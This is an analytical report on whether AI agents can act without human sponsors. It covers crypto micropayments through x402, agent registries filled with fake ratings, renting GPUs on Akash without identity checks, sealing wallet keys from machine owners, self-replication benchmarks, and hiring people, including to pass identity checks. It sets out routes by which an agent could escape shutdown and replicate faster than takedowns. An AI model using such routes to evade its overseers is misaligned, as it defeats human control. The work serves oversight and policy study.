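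The typical payment is tiny and looks like something an agent would make. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) reports, from the same Chainalysis study, that 87 percent of these payments were between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents. But in earlier Chainalysis data, cited in crypto.news' *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*, payments above one dollar made up 95 percent of the value.

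Bloomberg reported that agents had spent $24 million in 30 days. Levine notes in *The honest number behind AI agent payments* that the figure came from x402.org, the x402 protocol's own website. The data company Allium counted about $3 million on blockchains over the same period. After the analytics firm Artemis removed wallets that paid themselves or passed money in circles, $1.6 million remained. Levine works for a venture fund that invests in cryptocurrency, so he has little reason to prefer the smallest number.

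He doesn't explain why the first two figures differ by a factor of eight. Part of the reason may be that the sources count different payments as x402. In Ling and colleagues' data, transfers through the same USDC function totaled $772 million, but only $44.1 million of that went through known facilitators.

In July 2026, *Half of x402's Transaction Volume Is Artificial* (Vaughn, 2026) still quoted the $24 million figure, along with 75.4 million payments in 30 days. Ling and colleagues counted 64.3 million payments on Base in November 2025, but about 4.4 million a month in the first half of 2026. The figures quoted in July probably date from the previous autumn.

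Newer counts vary even more. Bitquery found $2.59 billion of payments with the x402 type of signature on five networks in August 2026, but 88 percent of it came from one contract that moves USDC between blockchains and has nothing to do with agents. Bitquery puts the agent-sized payments on Base and Polygon at about $57,000. The total was probably closer to $110,000, because Bitquery gives the same $57,000 for a single loop of one-cent payments on Polygon, and the nonstop wallet on Base would add about as much again. Those two loops made 83 percent of the agent-sized payments. Bitquery considers the other 2.2 million payments a month the true size of agent commerce.

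*Polygon Just Overtook Base in the Race for Real AI-Agent Payments* gives a much higher estimate of $32 million in "real" volume in July, after filtering out fake trades. Such a filter removes payments people make to themselves, but not payments from people who use the same kind of signature to place bets or trade. In August, a trading venue took $87.4 million of the $136.5 million that Bitquery found on Polygon.

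Filters are also hard to check. Artemis flagged an average of 64 percent of payments between November 2025 and February 2026, and 90 percent on the worst day, according to Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon real or gamed*. Artemis keeps its exact rules secret so that operators can't adapt to them, but this also prevents outsiders from testing them. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which also uses Artemis data, reports $15 million in payments from x402's launch to April 21, 2026, excluding wash trades and test payments.

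### Low use and a single currency

x402 can handle many payments. It settled tens of millions a month at its peak, although most of them were pointless. It also has a small working market in which some sellers have steady customers. Bitquery counted 80,642 addresses that took a payment on Base in July, and fewer than six percent of them took another in August. Among the 356 that had taken at least a hundred payments, more than nine in ten were still trading.

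The counts also miss agents that pay by card or send ordinary transfers from their own wallets, and they leave out the individual purchases within a session. An agent whose owner wants to avoid regulated firms might well skip the large facilitators, so x402 statistics are a poor guide to how many such agents exist.

The firmest finding is that buyers pay almost entirely in USDC. Hodge counted payments in any token, and 99.6 percent of the $52.7 million was in USDC. Nearly every merchant in the catalog he examined asks for it. Ling and colleagues searched only for USDC transfers on Base, so their data can't show what share of payments use other tokens. Circle can therefore freeze the money that almost every x402 buyer spends.

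### Too small and too many

Companies that monitor payments commonly look for large amounts and unusual numbers of transactions. Hodge points out that agents' payments fall below nearly every threshold for amount but exceed nearly every threshold for number of transactions.

The nonstop wallet on Base makes about 254,000 payments a day, worth some $1,800 in total. A monitor that flags payments over $1,000 would never catch it, because each payment is under a cent. A monitor that flags accounts making more than 100 payments a day would catch it in less than a minute, but it would flag every busy agent just as fast, so the alert would give an investigator almost no information.

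Adding up each wallet's payments helps, but one owner can have hundreds of wallets, as in the lnpay cluster, so the monitor has to link them to get a meaningful total. Ling and colleagues did this by tracing who funded the wallets, but only after the payments had settled. No person reviews an x402 payment before it goes through.

Hodge wants monitoring based on the number of payments rather than their value. His company sells monitoring and could benefit from this, but his arithmetic is right. At today's amounts, a payment that monitoring misses does little harm, so missed payments will matter mainly if the traffic grows.

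### A registry that anyone can fill in

An investigator who finds a suspicious wallet still has to learn who is responsible for it. Registration under ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum and similar networks, doesn't prove who the registrant is or that any AI is involved. Anyone can register an agent through the standard's contracts, which went live on January 29, 2026. Registration creates a token that belongs to the registrant's wallet and can point to a file describing the agent and its services. To name a different wallet for payments, the registrant must provide a signature from that wallet, which proves only control of that wallet's key.

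*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 170,000 registrations on three networks up to May 13, 2026. Only 3 percent on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid file and at least one live service.

The registry also collects ratings. Owners can't rate an agent from the address that owns it, but they can use another address, and a fake rating on Base typically costs less than a third of a cent. The researchers flagged 90.6 percent of reviewers on Base as coordinated fake accounts. Without those accounts' ratings, 86.8 percent of the rated agents there had no valid feedback. According to *AgentValve* (2026), a single top score is enough to lift the median rated agent's rating above 90, a level at which a buyer might trust it.

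This weakens Hodge's strict test, which accepts registration as one sign of an agent. Someone who runs a script can register it for a small fee, so even the 0.6 percent may include some scripts. Hodge warns that ownership claims in these registries are unverified and that most participants don't make them.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that a useful identity for an AI agent would link its operator, software version, wallet authority, permitted tasks and evidence of past behavior. Somebody would have to check those claims, and registration would have to be compulsory to reach the operators investigators most want to find.

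## Can an agent rent computing power without an identity check?

An AI agent can rent computing power without an identity check, at least in small amounts. Akash Network, a marketplace for computing power, rents machines to anyone with a funded wallet. An agent can rent enough there to run itself and a modest AI model. One of the strongest downloadable models needs hardware that costs about $46,000 a month, and Akash offers that hardware only on request.

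An agent needs computing power to run its own software and the language model that makes its decisions. The software, which keeps records, calls services and signs payments, can run on a cheap ordinary server. The model usually needs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. Many agents pay a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic for each request to a model, so they only have to rent the server.

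### Renting a chip on Akash

On Akash, independent data centers bid for customers' jobs, and a blockchain records the deals. Suppose an agent wants one H100, a data-center GPU made by Nvidia. The average price was $2.73 an hour on November 25, 2026, according to Akash Network's *GPU Rental Pricing*. Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle* describes the steps:

1. The agent gets some ACT, a credit worth about a dollar. With its own wallet, it does this by destroying AKT, the network's own token. An agent that holds only USDC has to trade it for AKT first.
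2. It writes a file listing the software to run, the chip and memory it needs, and the most it will pay. It then signs a transaction that posts the job on the blockchain and locks a deposit of at least 5 ACT in escrow, an account that the network's software controls.
3. For about five minutes, data centers can bid. Most bids arrive within two minutes, each with a price and details of the provider.
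4. The agent accepts a bid by signing another transaction. This creates a lease and fixes the price.
5. The agent sends the full job details straight to the provider, without putting them on the blockchain. The provider usually starts the software within a minute.
6. The network pays the provider out of escrow about every six seconds. At $2.73 an hour, each payment is a little under half a cent, and a deposit of 5 ACT lasts an hour and 50 minutes.

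Software can carry out every step, and nobody asks for a name at any of them. Javed's *Akash Network*, a company report on the first quarter of 2026, describes AkashGuard, which won third place at a hackathon in February. AkashGuard checks a set of running services every 30 seconds and uses a language model to diagnose failures. If the model is more than 70 percent confident, AkashGuard closes the faulty lease, posts a new job and accepts a bid, with no person involved. This is a demonstration, and the company describing it benefits from it, but the task is simple enough to make the account believable.

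A lease ends when the renter closes it, the provider closes it, or the escrow runs out. Akash Network's *Lease Management* lists four reasons a provider can give: an unstable workload, a planned hardware shutdown, a renter who never sent the job details, and an unspecified reason. A provider that objects to what an agent is doing can therefore end the lease without explaining why. Some leases include a notice period, and the blockchain rejects any attempt to close them early, but the provider can still unplug its machine at any time.

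If a provider closes a lease, the renter gets the unused deposit back and can post the job again. Providers' software bids automatically on jobs it can handle, according to Akash Network's *Providers & Leases*, so usually no person reviews the renter first. If several providers have the right chip, one provider's refusal delays the agent by only a few minutes. A government would have to get all of those providers to refuse the agent to keep it off the network.

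The company behind Akash can't easily do it either. Its main website used to serve both card customers and people with their own wallets. On May 18, 2026, the company moved the wallet users off the site, and their machines kept running because the leases were on the blockchain (Beauchamp, *Introducing Console Air*). Wallet users now have a separate open-source program they can run on their own computers. Akash Network's *Console Split* promises "no gatekeeping layer between the user and the chain". It also says card customers accounted for over 85 percent of spending on the old site, so most of the money spent there went through a bank anyway.

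### Accounts and promises elsewhere

Most companies that rent out computers require an account, so they can block a customer whatever the payment method. The *Terms & Conditions* of OctaSpace, a compute marketplace, require customers to be adults who can sign a binding contract. A person has to sign up, as with a bank account, but customers may run AI agents on the machines they rent.

RunPod, an American company that rents out GPUs, requires customers to declare that they are not on any sanctions list. It can immediately suspend those who declare this falsely, according to a copy of the terms kept by ConductAtlas. A declaration is much easier to give than proof, so this clause mainly gives RunPod a reason to close an account after discovering a problem. Google Cloud, one of the largest cloud providers, expressly covers customers' AI agents in its *Acceptable Use Policy*, so a customer can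 lose their account because of an agent's misconduct.

When a cloud company accepts only cards, a bank has usually verified the cardholder's identity. If the company starts accepting cryptocurrency, it loses that check unless it verifies customers itself. It can still close accounts and shut down machines.

An agent can buy a model's output from a reseller, which charges by the amount of text, instead of renting a GPU. Akash has a reseller service, AkashML, and a chat service, AkashChat. Akash Network's *Terms of Service* for AkashChat forbid users to generate malware, carry out automated abuse or get around usage limits, and Akash can suspend accounts that break these rules. So Akash rents machines to any wallet but has ordinary accounts for its more convenient services.

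A reseller is still easier to replace than the maker of a commercial model. Many companies can run the same open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. AkashML, for example, is one of many hosts that sell through OpenRouter, which passes requests to different hosts. An agent that loses its account with one host can buy the same model from another.

### How many chips there are, and at what price

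Akash is cheap compared with the large clouds. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) lists an H100 at $6.88 an hour from Amazon, $6.98 to $12.29 from Microsoft's Azure and $11.06 from Google. Narahari writes for Akash, but IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) takes the same figure for Google from Google's own price list. Large customers rarely pay these prices, since discounts for long commitments can be steep. Smaller GPU companies charge about what Akash does, and Akash Network itself puts the August median across the market at $3.38 an hour.

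A low average price doesn't guarantee that a chip is available. In the first quarter of 2026, Akash had an average of 334 GPUs on offer, with 84 in use, and 58 active providers, according to TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*, which summarizes a report by the research company Messari. (The summary also gives the share of GPUs in use as 33.7 percent, but 84 out of 334 is about a quarter.) By about May, the number available had dropped to 217, according to AMBCrypto. In 2025, Akash Network had claimed more than 1,000 GPUs, with 60 percent in use on average.

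Nanos, Nishball and Patel tried to rent GPUs from Akash for *Akash Network*, their review for the cloud ranking ClusterMAX. They couldn't get an H100 or the newer H200, and when they asked for an RTX 4090, a gaming chip, they had received no bids after a few hours. They concluded that Akash was "basically not ready for any workloads". That seems too harsh, since the network recorded 43,540 new leases in one quarter, though many of those were probably small jobs that didn't need a GPU. GPUs were also scarce elsewhere. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026 for *The Great GPU Shortage*, half the providers had sold out completely.

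Akash's lease revenue was $253,250 in the first quarter of 2026, about a quarter of what Wu reports for the same quarter of 2025. According to Javed, total spending on Akash since it began is $5 million. By comparison, Microsoft's contract with a single supplier, the former bitcoin miner IREN, is worth $9.7 billion, and Amazon offers Nvidia H100 and H200 GPUs in clusters of up to 20,000.

Other marketplaces publish larger numbers that are hard to trust. Wu found that io.net lists 327,000 devices, but only 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day. The total includes old registrations and fake devices from an attack in 2024. He also found that suppliers to Chutes, which runs AI models on the Bittensor network, received newly created tokens worth 20 to 40 times what customers paid. An agent that relies on such a network depends on a subsidy that could end.

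### Running a model that nobody can switch off

An agent that calls a commercial model sends each request to the company's servers with a key that identifies the account. The company can close the account at any time, and the agent then loses access to the model, however much money is in its wallet. This makes the model company a chokepoint even though it isn't a financial firm.

A company that publishes an open-weight model can't withdraw it from people who already have a copy. An agent that runs on the model still needs a machine, and the owner can turn that machine off, but the agent can then load the same model on another one.

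The strongest open-weight models are very large. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is 1.56 terabytes, the same size as its predecessor K3. Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more GPUs but hasn't published a minimum, according to the cloud company Northflank. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) shows K3.1 Pro running on a single machine with eight Nvidia B300s. At 288 gigabytes each, the eight GPUs have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, which holds the model and leaves about 740 gigabytes for the text it is working on.

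The table gives the cost of running a model nonstop for 30 days. The first two rows use Akash's November prices, and the last two use the August market median of $7.98 an hour for a B300.

| Model | Hardware | Per hour | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small open-weight model | One RTX 4090 | $0.36 | $259 |
| gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025 | One H100 | $2.73 | $1,966 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Eight B300s | $63.84 | $45,965 |
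| Kimi K3.1 Pro at the scale Moonshot recommends for K3 | 64 B300s | $510.72 | $367,718 |

Moonshot's recommendation is for companies serving many users, so a single agent could manage with eight chips. Those would still cost several times the $5,000 to $11,000 a month that all agents together paid through x402, by Hodge's strict test, and more than half of Akash's average monthly revenue in early 2026.

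Akash shows no price for the B300, and customers have to request access, so an agent would have to go through a person who can ask questions. Twenty-four H100s would also hold the model, for about $47,000 a month at Akash's price. But they would normally be spread across three machines that need a fast connection between them, and the ClusterMAX reviewers couldn't get even one of those machines.

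The technical work is a smaller obstacle. The cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 the day after Moonshot released it, and the model was answering requests 11 minutes after the software started. The vLLM project's *Kimi K3* gives ready-made commands for running the model with vLLM, which is free software. An agent that can rent the hardware can probably use these commands.

Several agents could share one machine and split the bill, since it can answer many requests at once. But whoever ran the machine and collected the money could refuse to serve any of them. A single agent without a large budget can therefore only run a model that fits on one or two GPUs, which will be considerably weaker than the best models.

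### Hiding a key from the machine's owner

An agent that rents a computer from a stranger risks theft, because the owner of an ordinary machine can read everything in its memory, including the private key to the agent's wallet. A trusted execution environment, the sealed part of a processor introduced earlier, is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts the memory that the agent's program uses, so the owner's software can read only scrambled data.

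An agent can create its key inside the sealed area and publish only the address. The chip can prove to outsiders that the key is sealed in, through a procedure called attestation. Akash Network's *Confidential Compute* describes how an outsider sends a random 64-byte number and the chip returns a signed report. The report contains measurements of what is running and the same number, which shows that the report is new. The outsider checks the signature against certificates published by AMD, Intel or Nvidia. The program can also have its wallet address put into the report, which ties the wallet to that software.

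Spore.fun, an experiment that began in December 2024, used this method. Its agents ran in trusted execution environments on Phala, a network that rents them out, and each agent's software derived its wallet key inside that environment. The aim was to stop anyone from taking an agent's money, including the people who started it. This works only if nobody can change the agent's software, because a developer who can install updates could install one that reveals the key.

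The owner of the machine can still turn it off. Allen and colleagues divide computer security into confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a trusted execution environment provides only the first two. If the only copy of the key was in that machine's memory, turning it off also means losing the money. Phala's software addresses this with a key service that runs in sealed hardware and can give the same key to the same program on another machine. The agent then depends on that service as well.

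The agent also has to trust the chip maker, which designed the seal and signs the certificates. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a security blog whose writer supports the technology, argues that new vulnerabilities are found in it every year and that attestation doesn't work at scale.

Physical attacks are a particular problem on an open marketplace, because the host may be a stranger with physical access to the machine. Akash's founder, Osuri, writes in *Confidential Compute Comes to Akash* that even people with physical access can't read the encrypted memory. But in October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they placed a device between the processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems, using equipment that cost under $1,000. These included keys for signing attestation reports, which would let a dishonest host fake a sealed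 machine. Intel and AMD regard physical attacks of this kind as outside what their products defend against.

Akash added trusted execution environments in July 2026 and still labels them experimental. Osuri acknowledges that requesting one doesn't prove you got one, and Akash's demonstration skips attestation, the check that would prove it. The demonstration runs Llama 3.2 3B, which is roughly a thousand times smaller than Kimi K3. Large models are harder to protect because they are spread over several GPUs. The H100 generation doesn't encrypt the data passing between GPUs, but the newer generation that includes the B300 does.

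An agent could instead keep only its wallet software in the sealed area and call a model running somewhere else. This protects the wallet's key but not the agent's decisions, because whoever runs the model can read the agent's requests and alter the answers. A false answer could lead the agent to sign a payment to a thief.

### What tests of AI models have found

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues), which measures whether a model can copy itself to new machines and keep running without permission. RepliBench divides this into getting money and computing power, stealing the model's own parameters, installing them on new machines, and staying in operation. The researchers tested five models on 20 families of tasks. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time in 15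 families, and in nine on the hardest versions alone.

The models could already rent machines from cloud companies and write programs that spread copies of themselves. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that kept running reliably. The researchers concluded that the models weren't yet a credible threat but were improving quickly.

An agent that runs an open-weight model and rents from a marketplace like Akash avoids two of the obstacles in RepliBench. It doesn't have to steal its parameters, because anyone can download them, and it doesn't have to pass an identity check. It still has to get money, and it has to keep itself running, which was among the hardest parts for the models of 2025.

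In December 2025 the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave the best models a success rate of about 60 percent on its self-replication tests, up from about 5 percent in 2023. The tests are simplified, so an agent would do worse against real providers, outages and defenders. But models have improved a great deal since then, and these results are probably a poor guide to what the best ones can do now.

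### Making compute companies check their customers

The US Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have required American cloud companies, and foreign resellers of their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers. They would have had to collect each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses. The department's main concern was foreign hackers who rent American servers to hide where their attacks come from. The rule would also have required companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

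The reporting requirement came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The identity checks came from a separate January 2021 order, which the revocation left in place.

Cloud companies objected to the cost and warned that foreign customers would move to providers in other countries. Identity checks also raise a privacy objection, because a company can't tell which customers are foreign without checking everyone. Criminals can pass a check with stolen documents or pay somebody to sign up for them. An agent with a willing human accomplice could do the same, so identity checks work less well against it than against an agent acting alone.

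On Akash, such a rule would probably fall on the data centers, since they rent out the machines. American providers could comply by bidding only on jobs from wallets whose owners they had verified. Foreign providers outside the rule could carry on as before. Still, a data center is a much easier target for a government than a blockchain, because it has a building, an electricity bill and a legal owner, none of which can quickly move to another country.

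*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed checking only customers who use very large amounts of computing power. This answers much of the objection about cost and privacy, because ordinary customers would not be checked. The scheme was designed to catch companies training the most advanced models, which takes thousands of GPUs. An agent renting one H100, or even the eight B300s that Kimi K3.1 Pro needs, would fall far below any threshold set for that purpose.

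## Can an agent hire people, and earn its own income, in cryptocurrency?

An AI agent can hire people and pay them in cryptocurrency, through a marketplace or directly. On the best-known marketplace, people rather than agents seem to post most of the jobs, and few of the workers have earned anything. Earning is harder for an agent than hiring. An agent that earned enough cryptocurrency would never need an exchange to fund its wallet, but there is little evidence that any agent has covered its own costs for long.

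### Hiring through a marketplace

RentAHuman is a website where AI agents hire people for tasks the agents can't do themselves. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his cofounder, Patricia Tani, launched it in early February 2026, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). An agent can use the site through an ordinary programming interface or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for language models to use outside software. A job runs like this:

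1. The agent searches workers' profiles by skill, place and hourly rate, or posts a task with a price and the proof it wants.
2. People apply, and the agent picks one.
3. The agent's money goes into escrow, which means that a third party holds it until the job is finished.
4. The worker does the job and sends proof, such as a photo or a video.
5. The agent or its owner approves the proof, and the platform releases the money.

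When RentAHuman opened, workers received stablecoins, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* lists cryptocurrency, Stripe and platform credits as ways to pay. Whichever method an agent uses, the company running the site can turn it away. If the money goes through Stripe, a regulated intermediary can also refuse the payment.

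*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) reports that RentAHuman had 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of its launch. Growth then slowed, with 776,000 workers reported in July by JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) and more than 787,000 profiles now advertised by RentAHuman. In *RentAHuman*, a page in the directory of the startup investor Y Combinator, Liteplo claims $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks, or about four cents per user. Recurring revenue normally means subscriptions, so this figure doesn't measure what workers earned.

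Work was much scarcer than workers. Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 listings that were visible on February 20. Because one listing can have hundreds of places, these offered 12,049 in total. Workers had filled 295 of them, or 2.4 percent (elsewhere the paper gives a rate of 0.8 percent). Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no hires. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot. The poster never accepted the application or paid.

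Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, had the same experience over two days in February. He offered to work for $5 an hour and no agent contacted him, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He applied for a $10 job listening to a podcast and posting about it, and heard nothing back. An agent called Adi then accepted him for a $110 job delivering flowers to Anthropic, and sent him ten messages within 24 hours when he hesitated. Futurism's *Boss Moves* describes the delivery as a marketing stunt for an AI startup. Rogers dropped the job and earned nothing over the two days.

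These tests took place in the site's first weeks, and some people have earned money there since. In October, *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reported that somebody in Budapest had earned $70 for holding up a sign for two hours. Somebody in Porto earned €9 for walking slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and filming it. The listing gave no reason. The Budapest sign read "An AI hired me for this job", but the employer was a Hungarian artist, Peter Weiler, who wanted to try out the site.

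### Who is really hiring

Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT, counted 779 listings, of which 676 were labeled "human", 72 were labeled as an agent or bot, and 31 were labeled "other". He warned that nobody can verify the labels from public data.

The site probably labels some agents as human. In Mehta and Deshkumar's sample, 99 of the 303 listings came in through MCP or the programming interface, yet the site labeled every MCP listing as human. The researchers call their 33 percent a lower limit because an agent can also use the ordinary website through a browser. At best it is a lower limit on automation, since a person's script can also use MCP or the programming interface. One MCP account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, which is too fast for someone typing but easy for a short program.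 As with x402 payments, the record shows how a request arrived but not whether a language model came up with it.

A few listings do look like an agent's own work. One, from an account called "Clawdia", requested delivery of a particular item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another, which gave the reason "I need a body", offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with measurements and screw positions.

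Others asked for help with fraud. Mehta and Deshkumar found a listing that offered $150 for each verified account at a financial platform, and five that offered small sums for signing up to cryptocurrency or financial sites and completing the identity check. Such listings could weaken any control that relies on checking identities, because an agent with no identity can try to hire somebody who has one. The worker takes a serious legal risk for a few dollars, perhaps without knowing it. The marketplace could refuse much of this business. The researchers' seven simple screening rules flagged 52 of the listings, only one of them wrongly, though a careful poster could reword a request to get past them.

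### Escrow without a company

An agent can hire someone without using a marketplace. It can find a worker by email and put the payment into a smart contract, which holds the money so that no company has to.

Suppose the agent wants to pay someone 70 dollars to hold up the Budapest sign. It sends 70 USDC to a contract that names the worker's address, a deadline, and the address that can approve the work. The worker holds up the sign and sends a video. If the approver signs a message accepting it, the contract pays the worker. If the deadline passes without approval, the contract returns the money to the agent. No company holds the 70 USDC in the meantime, although Circle can still freeze it.

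The contract can use only data on its own blockchain. It can check that a signature is valid, that the deadline has passed, and that it holds 70 dollars. It can't check whether anyone stood in a square in Budapest, so a person or system outside the blockchain has to report that, and the contract will act on a false report just as it would on a true one.

If the agent must approve the payment, it can take the work and refuse to pay, as the owner of the Instagram page did. If the contract instead pays automatically unless the agent objects, a worker can send a fake video and hope the agent doesn't notice. A neutral arbitrator is fairer, but a person who watches the video and hears both sides will want more than the €9 that the Porto job paid. Any arbitrator is also a chokepoint, and can take bribes or stop answering.

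Some developers want AI models to judge the work. Chainlink, whose software brings outside data to blockchains, lists a hackathon prototype in which several independent computers each use a language model to assess a piece of work, and the contract pays only if enough of them agree. In AgentBazaar, another prototype on Chainlink's site, a contract releases USDC if an AI gives the work a high enough score. Agents do the work in both prototypes, so the AI can at least inspect the finished file.

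AI judges have been too generous even with digital files. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, by the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reports that its AI judge accepted 18.8 percent of the freelance projects one model completed, whereas human experts accepted 8.3 percent. Physical work is harder to judge because the AI judge sees only what the worker sends. Asking ten computers instead of one guards against one computer reporting a false verdict, but it doesn't help if all ten receive the same forged photo.

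Few landlords accept stablecoins, so a worker paid in USDC usually has to sell it to pay rent. The exchange or other off-ramp that handles the sale will ask the worker for identification.

### An agent with no sponsor

An agent needs money to hire people, and earning its own would free it from relying on an owner who buys USDC at an exchange. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a paper from the National University of Singapore and UC Berkeley, examine what an agent would need to keep running on its own earnings. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that gets and spends the resources it needs without ongoing human participation. They think such agents are possible in the near term, and describe four levels of progress toward them.

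| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks with accounts, computers and money that a sponsor provides | The sponsor ends the program or cancels its accounts |
| 2. Self-funding | Controls its own money and earns at least what it spends | Whoever runs its computer turns it off |
| 3. Replicating | Rents new machines and moves its keys, memory and instructions to them | Others remove copies faster than new ones start, or its one way of earning dries up |
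| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also rewrites its own strategies, tools and code, and tests the changes | No single organization |

An agent reaches level 2 when it breaks even. Qu and colleagues write the condition as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a month. The costs on the right are inference (running the language model), outside tools, servers and storage, blockchain transaction fees, and redoing work after failures.

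In an illustrative example, an agent writes product descriptions at 20 dollars each and attempts 1,000 a month. It spends 3,000 dollars a month: 2,000 on inference, 400 on tools, 90 on a server, 10 on transaction fees and 500 on repeat attempts. It breaks even if customers accept and pay for 150 descriptions. If they pay for only 100, it loses 1,000 dollars a month, and savings of 5,000 dollars would last five months. The acceptance rate affects its profit far more than transaction fees do.

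The inference figure is roughly what it costs to rent one H100 on Akash. An agent running Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own rented machine would have to sell about 2,300 descriptions a month just to pay for the hardware. Qu and colleagues point out that costs are falling, and cite a model that its maker says costs about a dollar an hour to run, or 720 dollars for 30 days.

Level 3 has its own condition, λ_spawn > λ_takedown, meaning that new copies of the agent start faster than existing ones are taken down. Suppose, again for illustration, that each copy starts another every 10 days on average and survives for 20 days on average. The number of copies then doubles about every two weeks. If the two figures are swapped, it halves in the same time.

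Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee survival, because a small group can die out by bad luck. In the standard mathematical model of births and deaths, a single copy with these favorable rates has a 50 percent chance of eventually leaving no descendants, and five copies have about a 3 percent chance. The model assumes that copies fail independently, but copies that share a wallet, a model host or a cloud company can all fail on the same day. Every new copy also has to find its own customers, so fast copying makes breaking even harder unless demand grows too.

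Qu and colleagues describe three ways to divide the money. Each copy can have its own wallet, all copies can share one that the developer set up, or each copy can keep what it needs and pass part of any surplus to a wallet it shares with the developer. If all copies share a single wallet, the developer can stop the agents by withdrawing the money. The researchers expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first.

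### What agents can earn from freelance work

The best evidence on whether agents could earn a living from ordinary work is the Remote Labor Index, a test by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. It consists of 240 real projects from freelancers on the hiring website Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the median project price as $200 and the average as about $633. Human experts compare the agent's work with what the paid professional delivered and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it.

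The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent (the newsletter Import AI, 2026, quotes an earlier figure of 16.1 percent). Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the best success rate is probably higher now.

A rough estimate from the test's prices and budgets suggests that the best agents of mid-2026 were already somewhere near breaking even on the cost of the work itself. If Fable 5 were equally likely to succeed at any price, its expected revenue per project would be 15.8 percent of $633, or about $100. The Center for AI Safety allowed it to spend up to $150 per project. Opus 4.8, an older and cheaper Anthropic model, succeeded on 8.3 percent of projects, which would bring in about $53 per project on a budget of up to $50. The assumption about prices is reasonable, since the models did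 no worse on projects that had taken people longer. The budgets are ceilings, so actual costs were lower.

That is a striking result for a test on which agents scored almost nothing a year earlier, but the test leaves out much of a freelancer's job. Its projects come with a finished brief and need no direct contact with clients. An agent working as a freelancer would have to find clients, persuade them to hire it, and handle complaints about the five projects in six that weren't good enough. It could take only the jobs it does well, but it would need to know which those are. The Center for AI Safety found that agents are too optimistic about their own output, so it added a second agent as a critic.

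The price of the agent's work would also fall. A client who knows that an agent can do a job for $50 won't offer $633, and a company running the same model could undercut an agent that also has to save for a server failure. Freelance websites usually require identification and pay through banks, so an agent that wants cryptocurrency has to find clients willing to pay that way.

Newer models still fall short of a good employee. Epoch AI, a research group, tests them on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the best two models averaged 65 percent of the points on the grading scheme. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested, including the two strongest on Epoch's general index, met the standard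 Epoch expects of employees. Work that scores 65 percent can be very useful to a colleague who finishes the job, but a customer who ordered a logo may pay nothing for one that still needs work.

Agents did badly in two real-money tests in 2025. Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month, and the shop lost money, partly because customers talked Claude into discounts. The company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two weeks. Two made a profit and four lost heavily. Two weeks is too short to separate skill from luck, and today's models are far more capable, so neither test shows whether an agent could trade or run a shop profitably now.

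Qu and colleagues mention a developer who reported that his agent wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about ten cents a post. The money came through a platform's payment program, which the platform can end. An agent that sells services over x402 doesn't depend on such a program and is paid in USDC. But by Hodge's strict test, all the agents using x402 together spend only enough to support two or three sellers with costs like those in the example above.

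### Truth Terminal and its coin

The largest sums that agents have received came from speculation. Andy Ayrey, a developer in New Zealand, started Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a Twitter account, in 2024. It posted crude jokes and posted about wanting money, and that July the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. In October an anonymous person created a coin called GOAT, based on one of the bot's jokes. Truth Terminal promoted the coin, and people sent some to its wallet. By November GOAT's total market value exceeded a billion dollars, and the bot's holdings were worth more than a million dollars at market prices.

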